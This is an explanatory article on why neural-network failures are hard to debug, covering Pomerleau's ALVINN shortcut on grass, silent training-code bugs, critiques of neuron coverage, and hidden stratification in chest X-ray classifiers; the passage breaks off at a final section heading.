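# Debugging neural networks: why their failures are hard to locate, predict and repair

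## What is a bug in a neural network?

Debugging means finding out why a computer system behaves wrongly and fixing it. In ordinary software, the cause is usually a line of code that somebody wrote. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on a large collection of numbers, which an automatic procedure called training sets from examples. A network can therefore give wrong answers even when every line of its code is correct.

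Dean Pomerleau ran into this around 1991, as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. His network, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), could steer a vehicle from camera images after a few minutes of training on a human's driving. On one run the vehicle steered itself for about four miles, then reached a bridge and swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to intervene. Pomerleau recalled in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) that he found the cause only after extensively testing how the software responded to different images. The network had been using the grass beside the road to determine the road's direction, and the bridge had no grass. The article places his drives on city streets, but his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), describes a four-lane divided highway. The thesis is probably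 more reliable because he wrote it within a year or so of the event.

### How the driving network worked

The network was tiny by present standards. The camera picture, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, supplied 960 brightness values. Each of four "hidden units" multiplied each brightness value by a separate number, called a weight, then added up the products and squeezed the total into the range from −1 to +1. Thirty output units then did the same with the four results. Each output unit stood for one steering direction, from sharp left to sharp right, and the vehicle steered towards the peak of activity. In the lecture slides *ALVINN*, Waibel counts 3,994 weights, including one constant offset for each unit.

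An algorithm called backpropagation set those 3,994 weights using examples of Pomerleau's driving. While he drove, the computer recorded pictures of the road and paired each with the direction in which he was steering at that moment. That direction is the picture's label, the answer that the network should give. For each pair, backpropagation compared the network's steering direction with the label and adjusted every weight slightly to reduce the difference. About a hundred rounds of this, over a store of 200 pictures that the system kept refreshing, took roughly four minutes. The result is a trained network, and the mapping it computes from pictures to steering directions is its learned function. Today's networks have far more weights, but training still proceeds by small corrections of this sort.

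The method is attractive because it spares the programmer so much work. Pomerleau points out in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that, for a conventional driving program, somebody has to decide which features of the road matter, write detectors for them, and write a rule that turns their positions into steering. Training determines all of this from examples, so nobody has approved the features the network uses.

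The highway training covered less than two miles of road, and throughout it the grass median appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the picture. The further left the vehicle was, the larger the triangle and the more the vehicle needed to turn right. The triangle's size therefore predicted the correct steering well, and training gave large weights to the pixels in the upper corners and little weight to the middle and bottom of the picture, where the road was. The triangle was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. On the bridge, a concrete barrier stood where the grass had been.

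Pomerleau could see some of this by arranging each hidden unit's weights in the shape of the camera picture. He also varied the position and angle of the road in the input, step by step, and recorded how each hidden unit responded. Even in networks this small, he could not explain everything he saw. One had a column of large weights along the right edge of the picture, which he called puzzling.

Developers normally estimate how often a trained network will go wrong by keeping some labelled examples out of training and measuring the error on those. Such a collection is a held-out test set. Pomerleau tested his highway network on 180 pictures, of which 32 showed a guardrail on the left side of the road, something largely missing from the training pictures. On those 32 the average steering error was more than double the average for the whole set. The guardrail pictures form what is here called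 a failure region: a set of related inputs on which the error rate is far above the model's average. (For a steering network, "error rate" means the average size of the steering error.)

He could measure the problem only because his test pictures included guardrails. If all 180 had come from a stretch of road lined entirely with grass, the average error would have looked fine and the failure region would have been a blind spot, meaning a failure region that the available training and test data do not reveal. Test data can also hide a failing group in subtler ways, even when it includes members of that group.

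A system ultimately has to perform well on its deployment distribution, meaning the inputs it receives in use and how often each occurs. For ALVINN, these were the pictures from every mile it would drive by itself, including bridges, passing trucks and bad weather. A test set is a sample meant to represent this distribution, but it may represent it poorly. Pomerleau found, for example, that a network trained without snow could not drive in snow. A road is normally brighter than the ground beside it in the processed camera picture, and snow reverses the contrast.

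### Debugging a three-line program

Compare a program that is meant to average a list of speed readings:

```
def average(speeds):
    total = sum(speeds)
    return total / (len(speeds) - 1)
```

A user complains that the averages are too high. The first step is to reproduce the failure. Given the readings 40, 50 and 60, the program returns 75 instead of 50, every time and on any computer.

Next, the programmer locates the cause by printing the intermediate value. The total is 150, which is correct, so the second line works and the error must be in the third, which divides by one less than the number of readings.

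The repair is to delete "− 1". This corrects the answer for every list, including lists that nobody has tried. It also fixes a failure that nobody had reported, a crash on lists with a single reading.

Finally, the programmer reruns the program on inputs whose correct outputs are known, to check that nothing else broke. This is possible because the program has a specification, which states the correct output for every permitted input. Here, the correct output for any list with at least one reading is the sum of the readings divided by their count.

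ALVINN had only examples of one man's steering, with no such statement and no equivalent of the third line. Its dependence on grass was spread across weights that were also needed for useful steering, which begins to explain why each of the four steps is difficult on a trained network.

### A mistake in the code

Three quite different things can be wrong when a network misbehaves, and Pomerleau's vehicle supplies an example of each.

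Pomerleau's training code contained a mistake. Human drivers keep to the middle of the lane, so pictures recorded from their driving never show what to do after drifting out of it. To supply those examples, the software made 14 shifted and rotated copies of each camera picture, as if the vehicle were up to 0.6 metres to one side, and calculated the steering that would bring it back. Shifting a picture leaves an empty strip along one edge, which the software has to fill. The first version copied the nearest visible patch of ground, which smeared the painted lines sideways. The length of the smear was closely related to the correct steering, and the network came to depend on it. Real camera pictures have no smears, so the network performed poorly on the road.

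*Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* describes the correction, a new rule that extended the lines parallel to the road. Pomerleau trained one network with each rule on the same recorded images and tested both on 100 separate images. The average steering error was 3.5 output units with the old rule and 2.2 with the new one.

The faulty version never crashed or printed an error message. Faults in training code are often silent because training adjusts the weights to suit whatever computation the code performs. If a programmer leaves out a layer or picks a poor setting for the size of the weight changes, the remaining weights can often partly compensate. The resulting network works, but less well than it should, and usually nobody knows beforehand how well it should work.

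Jahan (2026), in *Deep4ge*, gives some idea of how hard such mistakes are to spot. She took 59 network-training programs that developers had posted on a programming forum, got them to run correctly, and then planted known mistakes in them, one at a time. The collection has 14,227 training runs, 9,845 of them faulty. Developers commonly watch the training loss, which measures the error on the training examples and should fall as training passes repeatedly through the data. When the mistake was in a setting such as the size of the weight changes, the typical loss began too high but recovered within about seven passes. When it was in the layers or the rule for updating the weights, the typical loss stayed close to that of a fault-free run.

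Jahan also trained a classifier to identify the faulty runs from 30 measurements taken at the last pass. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faulty runs caught with the share of alarms that are right, was 0.816. Labelling every run faulty scores 0.818, because most of them are. The Matthews correlation coefficient is a stricter measure that gives 0 for labelling every run faulty and 1 for perfect sorting. The classifier scored 0.150 on it, or 0.227 with measurements from the whole run, so the measurements help identify faulty runs, but only a little.

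These mistakes were planted in fairly simple programs, none of which used the transformer design behind current language models, so the figures may not apply to real bugs in large systems. The collection may also make silent faults look easier to catch than they are, because Jahan dropped every planted mistake that made no clear difference to accuracy over 15 retrainings. This removed the mistakes that training had compensated for most completely.

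The mistake can also be in code that the developer did not write. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) covers bugs inside Keras and TensorFlow, two widely used libraries for building networks. Accuracy on the test set is an unreliable sign of these bugs because it also changes for harmless reasons, such as a different preparation of the data, and users have trouble telling a library's bug from their own error. According to *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), no universal automatic test can catch every silent bug, because what counts as a correct result varies with the library function, the input data and the context of the call.

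### A mistake in the data

ALVINN's labels came from a human driver's steering. If the driver's attention wandered for a moment while the computer was collecting a picture, the computer stored that picture with the wrong steering direction.

One of Pomerleau's early designs made this worse. To keep the store of pictures varied, his software discarded those on which the network's error was lowest. The network nearly always got mislabelled pictures wrong, so they would stay in the store for a long time, leaving only once the network had learned to copy the driver's mistake. Discarding the pictures with the highest error as well would not have solved this, because a high error might equally mean that a picture showed a new situation and was correctly labelled. He avoided the problem by giving every picture some chance of being replaced at random.

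Besides wrong labels, Stanford DAWN's *Debugging Training Data for Software 2.0* (2018) describes corrupted fields, errors in converting raw files, and bad splits between training and test data. A split is bad if, for example, someone sorts house sales by postal code and cuts the list in order, leaving no West Coast houses in the training set. Such mistakes can be very hard to find in a large dataset, but each is in a record, a conversion step or a split that somebody could identify and correct.

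### A wrong learned function from correct code and correct labels

No programming error caused the swerve at the bridge, and the pictures of grass were labeled with the right steering directions. Training had made the error on the examples small, as intended.

More driving would not necessarily have helped. Pomerleau argues that the grass remains a good indicator over many miles of highway and fails only in rare situations such as bridges. Even with a few bridge pictures in the training data, a network can lower its total error by using the grass everywhere else, even if its error on those few is large. A similar problem occurred on a dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side in the other, because the ditch it depended on was now on the left.

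*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) draws the boundary differently. It is based on 1,059 bug reports, code changes and forum discussions, and on interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. It also notes that a network can misbehave even when the code that builds it is free of bugs, but it counts an unrepresentative training set as a fault introduced in training. That is reasonable, but this section separates unrepresentative data from wrong labels for a practical reason. Someone who checks a dataset record by record can find a wrong label, whereas the same check on Pomerleau's two miles of highway would have turned up no bad records. Public bug reports may also give a lopsided picture of what goes wrong. Of the taxonomy's 92 detailed fault categories, 27 came only from the interviews. Humbatova and colleagues had expected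 this, since forums and code repositories mostly record problems at the level of code.

Stanford DAWN calls one popular example of this kind of fault an urban legend: a military classifier that was supposed to tell allied tanks from enemy ones but learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Pomerleau's case is supported by measurements, and he found a way to repair the fault. He first added random speckle to the training pictures, a standard remedy at the time, but the steering got worse because the speckle hid the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass visible. He then changed whole patches of the picture, mostly towards the upper corners, on three of every four showings, and this worked. The corners no longer predicted the steering, and the weights shifted towards the painted line at the left edge of the lane. The error on the guardrail pictures fell to about the level of the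 test set as a whole.

What follows is mainly about wrong learned functions like this, where there is no mistake in the code or the labels to correct. Pomerleau's repair fixed the failure he had understood. The new network crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles on the same highway without human intervention, a record at the time, until the road changed width and the network could no longer handle it.

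## Why do the usual debugging steps fail on a trained network?

Fixing the averaging program took four steps: reproducing the failure, locating its cause, repairing it, and rerunning the program on inputs with known answers. Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University, argues in an article for BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, that this kind of engineering fails on neural networks for "foundational reasons" and that better tools will not change this.

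Boiten argues that neural networks are not compositional. A system is compositional if people can understand it from what its parts do and how they fit together, without looking inside the parts. For example, a programmer who uses `sum` needs to know only that it returns a total, and somebody else has already checked that it does. Boiten calls a neural network's behaviour "emergent". An exact formula describes each neuron (a unit like those in ALVINN), but the formulas and connections are not much help in explaining what the whole network does.

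He argues that, as a result, nobody can test a network part by part, test coverage measures are meaningless for it, and retraining to fix one error is likely to cause others. He therefore concludes that using current AI systems in serious contexts is irresponsible. Some of the argument's four steps are stronger than others.

### Recognising a failure

Before engineers can reproduce a failure, they have to recognise it as one, which requires a specification of correct behaviour. Arithmetic provides one for computing averages, but nothing comparable exists for steering a vehicle. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) argues that people need machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot express the desired behaviour in program logic without relying on outside data. The lack of a specification is therefore inherent to these tasks.

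Developers can still write partial specifications. Yosinori Watanabe, an engineer at the chip-design software company Cadence, suggested in Semiconductor Engineering's *When AI Goes Awry* setting limits on acceptable behaviour in advance, because it may be impossible to single out one output of a statistical algorithm as a bug. "Stay on the road" is one such limit, and ALVINN broke it at the bridge. But the rule does not give the correct steering direction for a given picture.

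Many current systems, including the language models behind chatbots, can also give different answers to the same input. Boiten observes that one correct answer from such a system shows only that it can answer correctly, but developers can repeat the test to estimate how often it fails. If a model answers a question correctly in 970 of 1,000 runs, its failure rate on that question is about 3%, give or take one percentage point.

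A similar reply applies to his complaint that there are so many possible inputs that testing can never be more than "a drop in the ocean". The averaging program has infinitely many possible inputs too. The accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people the pollster asks, and hardly at all on the size of the country. Likewise, a random sample from the deployment distribution gives a good estimate of a network's average error rate, however many inputs are possible. But a poll provides little information about small groups that it barely reached, and measuring rare failures can require very large samples. Developers can therefore estimate how often a network fails through statistical testing and still not know where it fails.

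### Locating the cause

Printing the total worked because the second line of the averaging program had a specific function, and the programmer knew the result should be 150. In larger programs, unit tests check each component against a known correct result in the same way. Boiten writes that current AI systems have "no internal structure that relates meaningfully to their functionality". If so, a unit test would have no component to check.

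Some units inside a trained network can be interpreted. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes image classifiers whose early layers pick out edges and colours and whose last layers pick out noses, eyes and wheels, though it notes that a neuron can't always be matched to a feature. Pomerleau could also interpret some of ALVINN's hidden units. But nobody specified what a wheel detector inside a network should output for a given picture, so a developer who prints its output has no expected value to compare it with.

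Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, are looking for more structure of this kind. Boiten would "love to see compositional approaches to neural networks", although he expects them to be hard. His claim about missing parts is therefore best read as applying to today's networks and the tools for examining them.

Some tools do diagnose faults automatically, but their job is narrower. They monitor a training run to identify the mistake in the program that made it go badly. Jahan's Deep4ge collection contains seven kinds of planted mistakes, all in the model or the training code and none in the data. She trained a classifier to identify which kind a faulty run contained. Its F1 score was 0.700 for mistakes in how the program sets the initial weights, 0.075 for mistakes in the rule that updates them, and zero for mistakes in the activation function,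 which converts a neuron's weighted total into its output.

Reported results for existing tools have often been much better. In *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, Jahan (2026) investigated how far such results depend on the testing method, using 5,542 runs of 38 programs, each with a planted fault. The usual method splits the runs at random, so a tool has normally been trained on other runs of the same program before its test. Jahan compared this with holding back whole programs for the test.

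| Classifier, choosing among four kinds of fault | Programs seen in training | New programs |
|---|---|---|
| Jahan's simple classifier | 0.469 | 0.279 |
| Two existing tools, DEFault and DeepFD | above 0.65 | 0.32 |

These scores are balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged over the four kinds, so guessing would score 0.25. On new programs, the simple classifier was not clearly better than guessing.

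The classifiers had learned to guess the fault by recognising the program, because each program leaves its own pattern in the measurements and some faults are more common in some programs than in others. Using measurements from the first five passes through the data, a classifier identified the right program out of 38 in 62% of cases. Jahan then shuffled the fault labels among the runs of each program, so that a run's label depended only on its program, not on its actual fault. A classifier choosing among six kinds of fault still scored 0.41, compared with 0.47 on the true labels.

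One diagnosis did carry over to programs that Jahan's classifier had not seen. The classifier was good at recognising runs in which the error grew to more than a million. There were 219 such runs, and in 211 of them the error grew that large during the first pass. So a tool can give early warning that training is about to collapse, at least for planted faults in fairly small networks.

A tool that looks for signs of failed training will find nothing when training has succeeded in fitting the data, so it would not have helped with ALVINN's failure at the bridge.

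### Making a repair that stays local

Deleting "− 1" changed one operation, and the programmer could work out beforehand what this would do to every list. The usual repair for a network is retraining, which can change any of its weights.

Sculley and colleagues call the difficulty entanglement. If a model uses *n* input signals and the values of one change, training may give different weights to the other *n* − 1, even though those signals have not changed. Adding or removing a signal can have the same effect, as can changing a training setting or the selection of data. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Shankar and Garcia (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, give the example of a signal whose default value changes from 0 to −1, which can drastically alter the behaviour of a whole system.

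For example, suppose a model estimates a room's temperature as a weighted average of the readings from two thermometers whose random errors are independent. If the thermometers are equally accurate, the best weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If the first thermometer's typical error then doubles, retraining changes the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, because the best weight for each thermometer is inversely proportional to the square of its typical error.

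Suppose that the second thermometer, which nobody has touched, very occasionally reads 10 degrees too high. Before retraining, this error raised the estimate by 5 degrees, and now it raises it by 8. Retraining was the right response to the first thermometer's decline, but it made an unrelated failure worse.

Even correcting an error can do damage. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that has adjusted to a badly calibrated input signal. If the team responsible for the signal corrects it without notice, the model's predictions suddenly change.

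One suggestion is to split a problem among separate models where it divides naturally. Combining models that all attempt the same problem is riskier. Such combinations often work well because the models make different mistakes, so improving one model can make the whole system less accurate if its remaining mistakes coincide more often with those of the others.

The CACE slogan overstates the claim behind it, which is that the other weights *may* change. The claim comes from experience at Google, and the size of the effect will vary from system to system. Still, some spread is unavoidable, because a network applies what it has learned from one picture to others by using the same weights for both. Pomerleau wanted his repair to spread, since it would have been useless if it had fixed only the pictures he trained on.

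Boiten is therefore right that retraining is not a local repair, and this is true almost in principle. He also predicts that retraining is likely to introduce new errors, which developers can check by counting negative flips (inputs that the old version got right and the updated version gets wrong).

### Checking that nothing else broke

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change. Developers can do this with current AI systems by running the same inputs through the old and new versions and comparing the results, so Boiten's claim that it is "not possible" is wrong if taken literally. Sculley and colleagues recommend making the comparison separately for different slices of the data, meaning subsets whose members share a property.

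The main difficulty is that passing a test is weaker evidence for a network than for an ordinary program. If the repaired averaging program works on three varied lists, the programmer can reasonably expect it to work on others, because the same short calculation handles them all. If a network steers correctly on a thousand pictures of grassy roadside, she doesn't have the same reason to expect it to steer correctly on a bridge.

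Programmers often judge what their tests of an ordinary program have missed by measuring code coverage, the share of the program's statements that the tests run. This measure is useless for a network because the network's code performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the input. In most of the systems Pei and colleagues tested, a single randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code.

They proposed counting neurons instead. A test set *T* covers a neuron if at least one input in *T* pushes the neuron's output above a threshold *t*. Neuron coverage is the share of all neurons *N* that the set covers:

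NCov(*T*) = |{*n* in *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|

The method counts a neuron as covered once any input has activated it, although the printed formula says "for all *x*". In the paper's illustration, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, giving a coverage of 0.625. In the real networks, a single random input ran all the code but usually covered less than 10% of the neurons. Boiten rejects coverage on the grounds that the entire system takes part in every computation, and this result counts against that reason.

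However, the measure depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which the same input covers four at a threshold of 0 and only one at 0.75.

DeepXplore, the program that Pei and colleagues built, uses neuron coverage to create new tests. It starts from an input that several networks, trained separately for the same task, all place in the same class *c*. It picks one of the networks and alters the input in small steps so as to increase this quantity:

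(the other networks' total confidence in *c*) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's confidence in *c*) + λ₂ × (the output of a neuron not yet covered)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. Rules keep the changes to the picture realistic, for example by allowing only changes in brightness. When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to supply the correct answer. But if every network had learned to steer by the grass, they might all swerve at the bridge, and the comparison would miss the error.

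The program found thousands of errors in 15 networks, taking less than a second per error on average on a laptop. One driving network correctly steered left when shown a picture, but steered right, into the guardrail, when shown a slightly darker version.

It is much less clear that coverage was responsible for the success. The first two terms search directly for errors and would do so without the third. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that such methods probably succeeded because of this adversarial search, a deliberate search for changes that make a network fail.

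Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link between neuron coverage and errors. They modified two standard algorithms that search for small image changes that fool a network, adding a term that raises coverage. They then generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks, containing more than 200,000 images. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of images that fooled the network, while 33 showed a negative correlation. Raising coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

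Other studies found much the same with different measures. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tested a more elaborate coverage measure, based on how neurons in neighbouring layers affect one another, and found a correlation of −0.54 with the share of error-causing images across 200 test sets. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of that number.

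Much of this evidence concerns images that an algorithm altered to cause errors, so it may not apply fully to failures that arise naturally. Harel-Canada and colleagues also point out that research on ordinary software has cast doubt on whether code coverage tracks defects. Neuron coverage is modeled on code coverage, so it may share some of this weakness.

A simpler reason to expect trouble is that neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so it can miss failures that depend on a combination of neurons. Pei and colleagues imagine a classifier that mistakes a face for a car when its "nose" and "red" neurons are both active, as they might be for a picture of a clown. An ordinary face activates "nose" and a red car activates "red", so a test set can cover both neurons without including a clown.

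Neural Coverage, a newer measure from 2023, drops the threshold and measures how widely neurons' outputs vary across the tests. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower it. Two tests that give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two more, with outputs of +5 and −5, lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the tests now cover more of the network's behaviour. The measure's designers suggested ignoring any test that does not raise the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in experiments. The measure also has no maximum, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

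There is thus good evidence for Boiten's scepticism about coverage measures that count neurons, but other measures may still work. Kim and colleagues mention Input Domain Coverage, which examines the inputs instead. It uses a second network to describe them by a small number of features and counts the combinations of these features that the tests include. They report that it correlates strongly with fault detection. It is doubtful, however, that such a measure can register a feature missing from the data used to build it.

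He concludes that current AI is unfit for serious use, except in limited roles where other parts of a larger system can reliably detect and manage its errors, and in fields such as weather prediction, where people have always expected probabilities. His case against a particular use therefore depends on how well someone can catch the errors.

### What practitioners do instead

Little research has looked at how people who maintain neural networks deal with these problems. In *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) asked what difficulties maintainers have in testing, debugging and repairing networks, how well existing tools help, and what is missing. Their sign-up survey drew 228 responses, many of them invalid, and led to four interviews of 30 to 45 minutes. All four interviewees were academic researchers, and one also had industry experience,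 so the findings are only preliminary.

The interviewees blamed many failures on badly formatted or inconsistent input data, and they often checked by hand that arrays had the right dimensions at each stage. They used commercial dashboards to follow training, but some relied more on print statements, logs and small trials. One asked ChatGPT to write debugging code. They wanted tools that suggest fixes as well as display problems, and complained that tutorials teach people to build models without explaining what might go wrong. None of them seems to have expected full automation, and one said that software could check array dimensions but that deeper problems need a person.

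The researcher with industry experience came closest to having a regression suite. This researcher used CheckList, a tool for writing tests of how language models behave, and had scripts that recorded the details of every failure in a table. The same researcher had once found that a model was especially inaccurate on names that sounded like they came from a certain ethnic group. To address this, the researcher found more datasets with a high proportion of such names and retrained the model. Zohra and Johnson do not report whether accuracy on other names suffered.

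## How does missing data hide an error from every test?

Developers usually summarise a test in one number, the share of test inputs that the network gets wrong. That number is an average over groups of inputs, in which each group counts in proportion to its size:

total error = sum over all groups of (the group's share of inputs) × (the error rate in the group)

Suppose that bridges make up 0.5% of the pictures a driving network receives in use. The network gets 60% of them wrong, and 2% of everything else. Its true error rate is

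0.005 × 0.60 + 0.995 × 0.02 = 0.0229, or 2.29%.

If the test set has no bridges, the reported error is 2.00%. Nothing looks wrong, because the developer has no true figure to compare it with.

Now suppose the test set includes bridges, but at a tenth of their real rate. A set of 10,000 pictures then holds five bridges. The network will typically get three of them wrong, and the reported error is about 2.03%. In a test of this size, chance alone typically moves the number of errors by about 14 in either direction, so nobody would notice three more.

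A fully representative test set would hold 50 bridges and give an error rate of about 2.29%. That figure would be correct, but the developer couldn't tell from it that bridges, which make up 0.5% of the inputs, cause 13% of the errors. To find that out, somebody has to sort the test pictures into groups, with bridges as one of them.

### Why training and test data share their gaps

Developers usually collect one set of data, shuffle it and set aside part of it, perhaps a fifth, for testing. If nobody recorded a bridge, neither the training data nor the test data contains one. The network is then not trained on bridges, and the test cannot show whether it fails on them.

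Shuffling is useful because it makes the test part a fair sample of the collection. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) states the usual assumption that training and test data are independent draws from the same distribution. But that distribution may differ from the deployment distribution.

Small groups can also be missing from the test set by chance. If a collection contains three pictures of bridges and a randomly chosen fifth of the collection becomes the test set, the chance that it includes none of the three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

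Splitting the data by patient can expose some gaps. A magnetic resonance scan produces many similar images of the same patient, so a network tested on a random split can do well by recognising patients, much as Jahan's classifiers recognised programs. *More slices, less truth* reports that studies which pick test images at random usually have accuracies above 95%, whereas those that test on new patients get 60% to 90%. The studies also had different tasks, so the split may not explain the whole difference. In the paper's own experiments, the network's worst mistakes depended mainly on structures around the heart, not the heart itself.

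Splitting the data by patient does not show how a model performs at other hospitals if every patient went to the same one. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* tested a product at several centres in two countries, found that its performance varied between them, and called for each hospital to run its own checks. Splitting by a broader group, such as hospital or country, can expose another kind of gap, but only if someone suspects the gap and has the data to test for it.

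### Why a network can be confident in a gap

Many networks report a confidence along with their answer, and one might hope that it would drop on unfamiliar inputs. A very small classifier shows why it need not. Suppose it has to sort inputs into classes A and B using a single measurement *x*, and training has produced this rule:

confidence in B = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*x*))

All the training examples had values of *x* between −2 and 2. The confidence in B is 88% at *x* = 1, 98% at *x* = 2, and above 99.9999% at *x* = 10. It keeps rising because it depends on the input's distance from the boundary between the classes, not from the training examples. The formula gives a confidence for every *x*, but training compared its output with correct labels only between −2 and 2.

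A large network draws a much more complicated boundary, but its training has the same limitation. Training penalises confident mistakes only on the training examples, and a gap contains no examples. Many classifiers also convert their scores into percentages that must add up to 100. If the only classes are "car" and "lorry", the network has to divide 100% between them even when the picture shows a cow.

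Checking a model's confidence on a test set does not solve this. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration is also an average over the available data, so it leaves out any group missing from that data.

Developers can add an alarm that measures how far an input is from the training data. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), such alarms catch obvious outliers but struggle to detect subtle differences in how a machine took the image, even when these reduce accuracy. The paper also says that training encourages a network to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to the task. The network may therefore represent two X-rays almost identically even when they differ in an important but unfamiliar way.

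### Collapsed lungs with and without drains

A network can fail on a group that is well represented in the test set without anyone noticing. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network trained to detect pneumothorax on chest X-rays. In pneumothorax, air is trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray.

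The network was a public copy of CheXNet, a well-known classifier from 2017. Its data came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions but none for drains. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, then recorded whether each pneumothorax in the test set had a drain.

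The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

| Pneumothorax cases in the test set | AUC | Share of positive results that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not reported |
| With a drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
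| Without a drain (20% of cases) | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The network had apparently learned to use the drain as a sign of pneumothorax. Patients with a drain are already being treated, so a detector is most useful for patients without one, but the network performed much worse on them.

An AUC averages over groups of cases the way an error rate does, provided the comparison X-rays stay the same. With 80% of cases at 0.94 and 20% at 0.77, the overall AUC should be about 0.91. The reported 0.87 is lower, so the researchers probably did not calculate all three figures on the same set of X-rays. If the shares were reversed, so that 80% of cases had no drain, the average would fall to 0.80 with the same network.

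Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the problem hidden stratification, meaning that a single label covers several groups that differ in ways nobody has recorded. They found it in other datasets too. A network for hip fractures detected 98.1% of the 643 fractures in its test set, but only 91.1% of the 81 that crossed the neck of the thigh bone. By these figures, it missed about 12 fractures, and about seven of them were in this group, which made up 13% of the cases.

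The group on which a model fails can be large. In a collection of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", degenerative joint disease accounted for 43% of the abnormal cases. The model's AUC was 0.76 for this group and 0.91 overall. Only 60% of the joint disease cases were labelled abnormal in the collection, possibly because radiologists tend to leave unimportant findings out of their reports.

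These networks are now old, but the difficulty of finding such groups is not specific to them. Experts who list the groups in advance can include only those they have thought of. If they look through the errors afterwards, they have to spot a pattern by eye, and a rare group may produce too few errors to form one. Software can help, and in this case a simple clustering program partly separated the X-rays with drains from those without. Comparing groups also requires a record of who belongs to which, as *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* points out. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that the failures that matter to patients do not always correspond to the information developers have.

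### What happened when developers knew about the drains

Later studies tested whether developers could remove this fault once they knew about it. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) compared several detectors on 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. Several of the researchers worked for Siemens Healthineers, which developed some of the detectors. Among patients with a pneumothorax on one side, 75% had a chest tube, compared with 13% of patients without a pneumothorax.

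One prototype had an AUC of 0.767 for cases with a tube and 0.601 for cases without. It did no better than guessing when it had to distinguish patients with a pneumothorax but no tube from patients with a tube but no pneumothorax. For the final version, every positive training image had an outline of the collapsed lung's edge, which expert radiologists had checked. These outlines directed training towards the lung. The AUC rose to 0.892 with a tube and 0.831 without, even though this version had fewer training images, and the gap between the groups shrank by more than half. The final version was also trained on images from more hospitals, so the outlines may not account for all of the improvement.

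Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, got a better result with a commercial product trained on labels for 124 findings, including drains. On 2,557 examinations, its AUC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 among patients without a drain. The manufacturer funded the study and employed most of its authors, though one author, Oakden-Rayner, declared no competing interests.

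That study's results are less reassuring than they look. For the no-drain result, the researchers removed every patient with a drain, including those without a pneumothorax, so they did not test the software on the comparison that the Siemens prototype had failed. The test data also came from the same population as the training data, as the researchers acknowledge, so both may well be missing the same kinds of cases.

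Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, checked a Fujifilm product against CT scans, which show trapped air far more clearly. A chest tube was present in 45% of the pneumothoraces that the software found and 42% of those it missed, so there was no sign of the old fault of relying on chest tubes, although a sample of 114 cases could not rule out a small effect. But the software detected 69.5% of pneumothoraces in the upper part of the lung and only 37.5% of those in the lower part.

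Without the CT scans, this weakness might have stayed hidden. Pneumothorax is hard to see when the patient is lying down, and specialists reading the same kind of X-ray without the software detected only 65.6% of cases. If doctors had labelled the data from X-rays alone, they would have marked many difficult cases as healthy in both the training set and the test set. Both sets would still include those X-rays, but the software would be scored as correct when it missed the pneumothorax in them.

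### Estimating how much is missing

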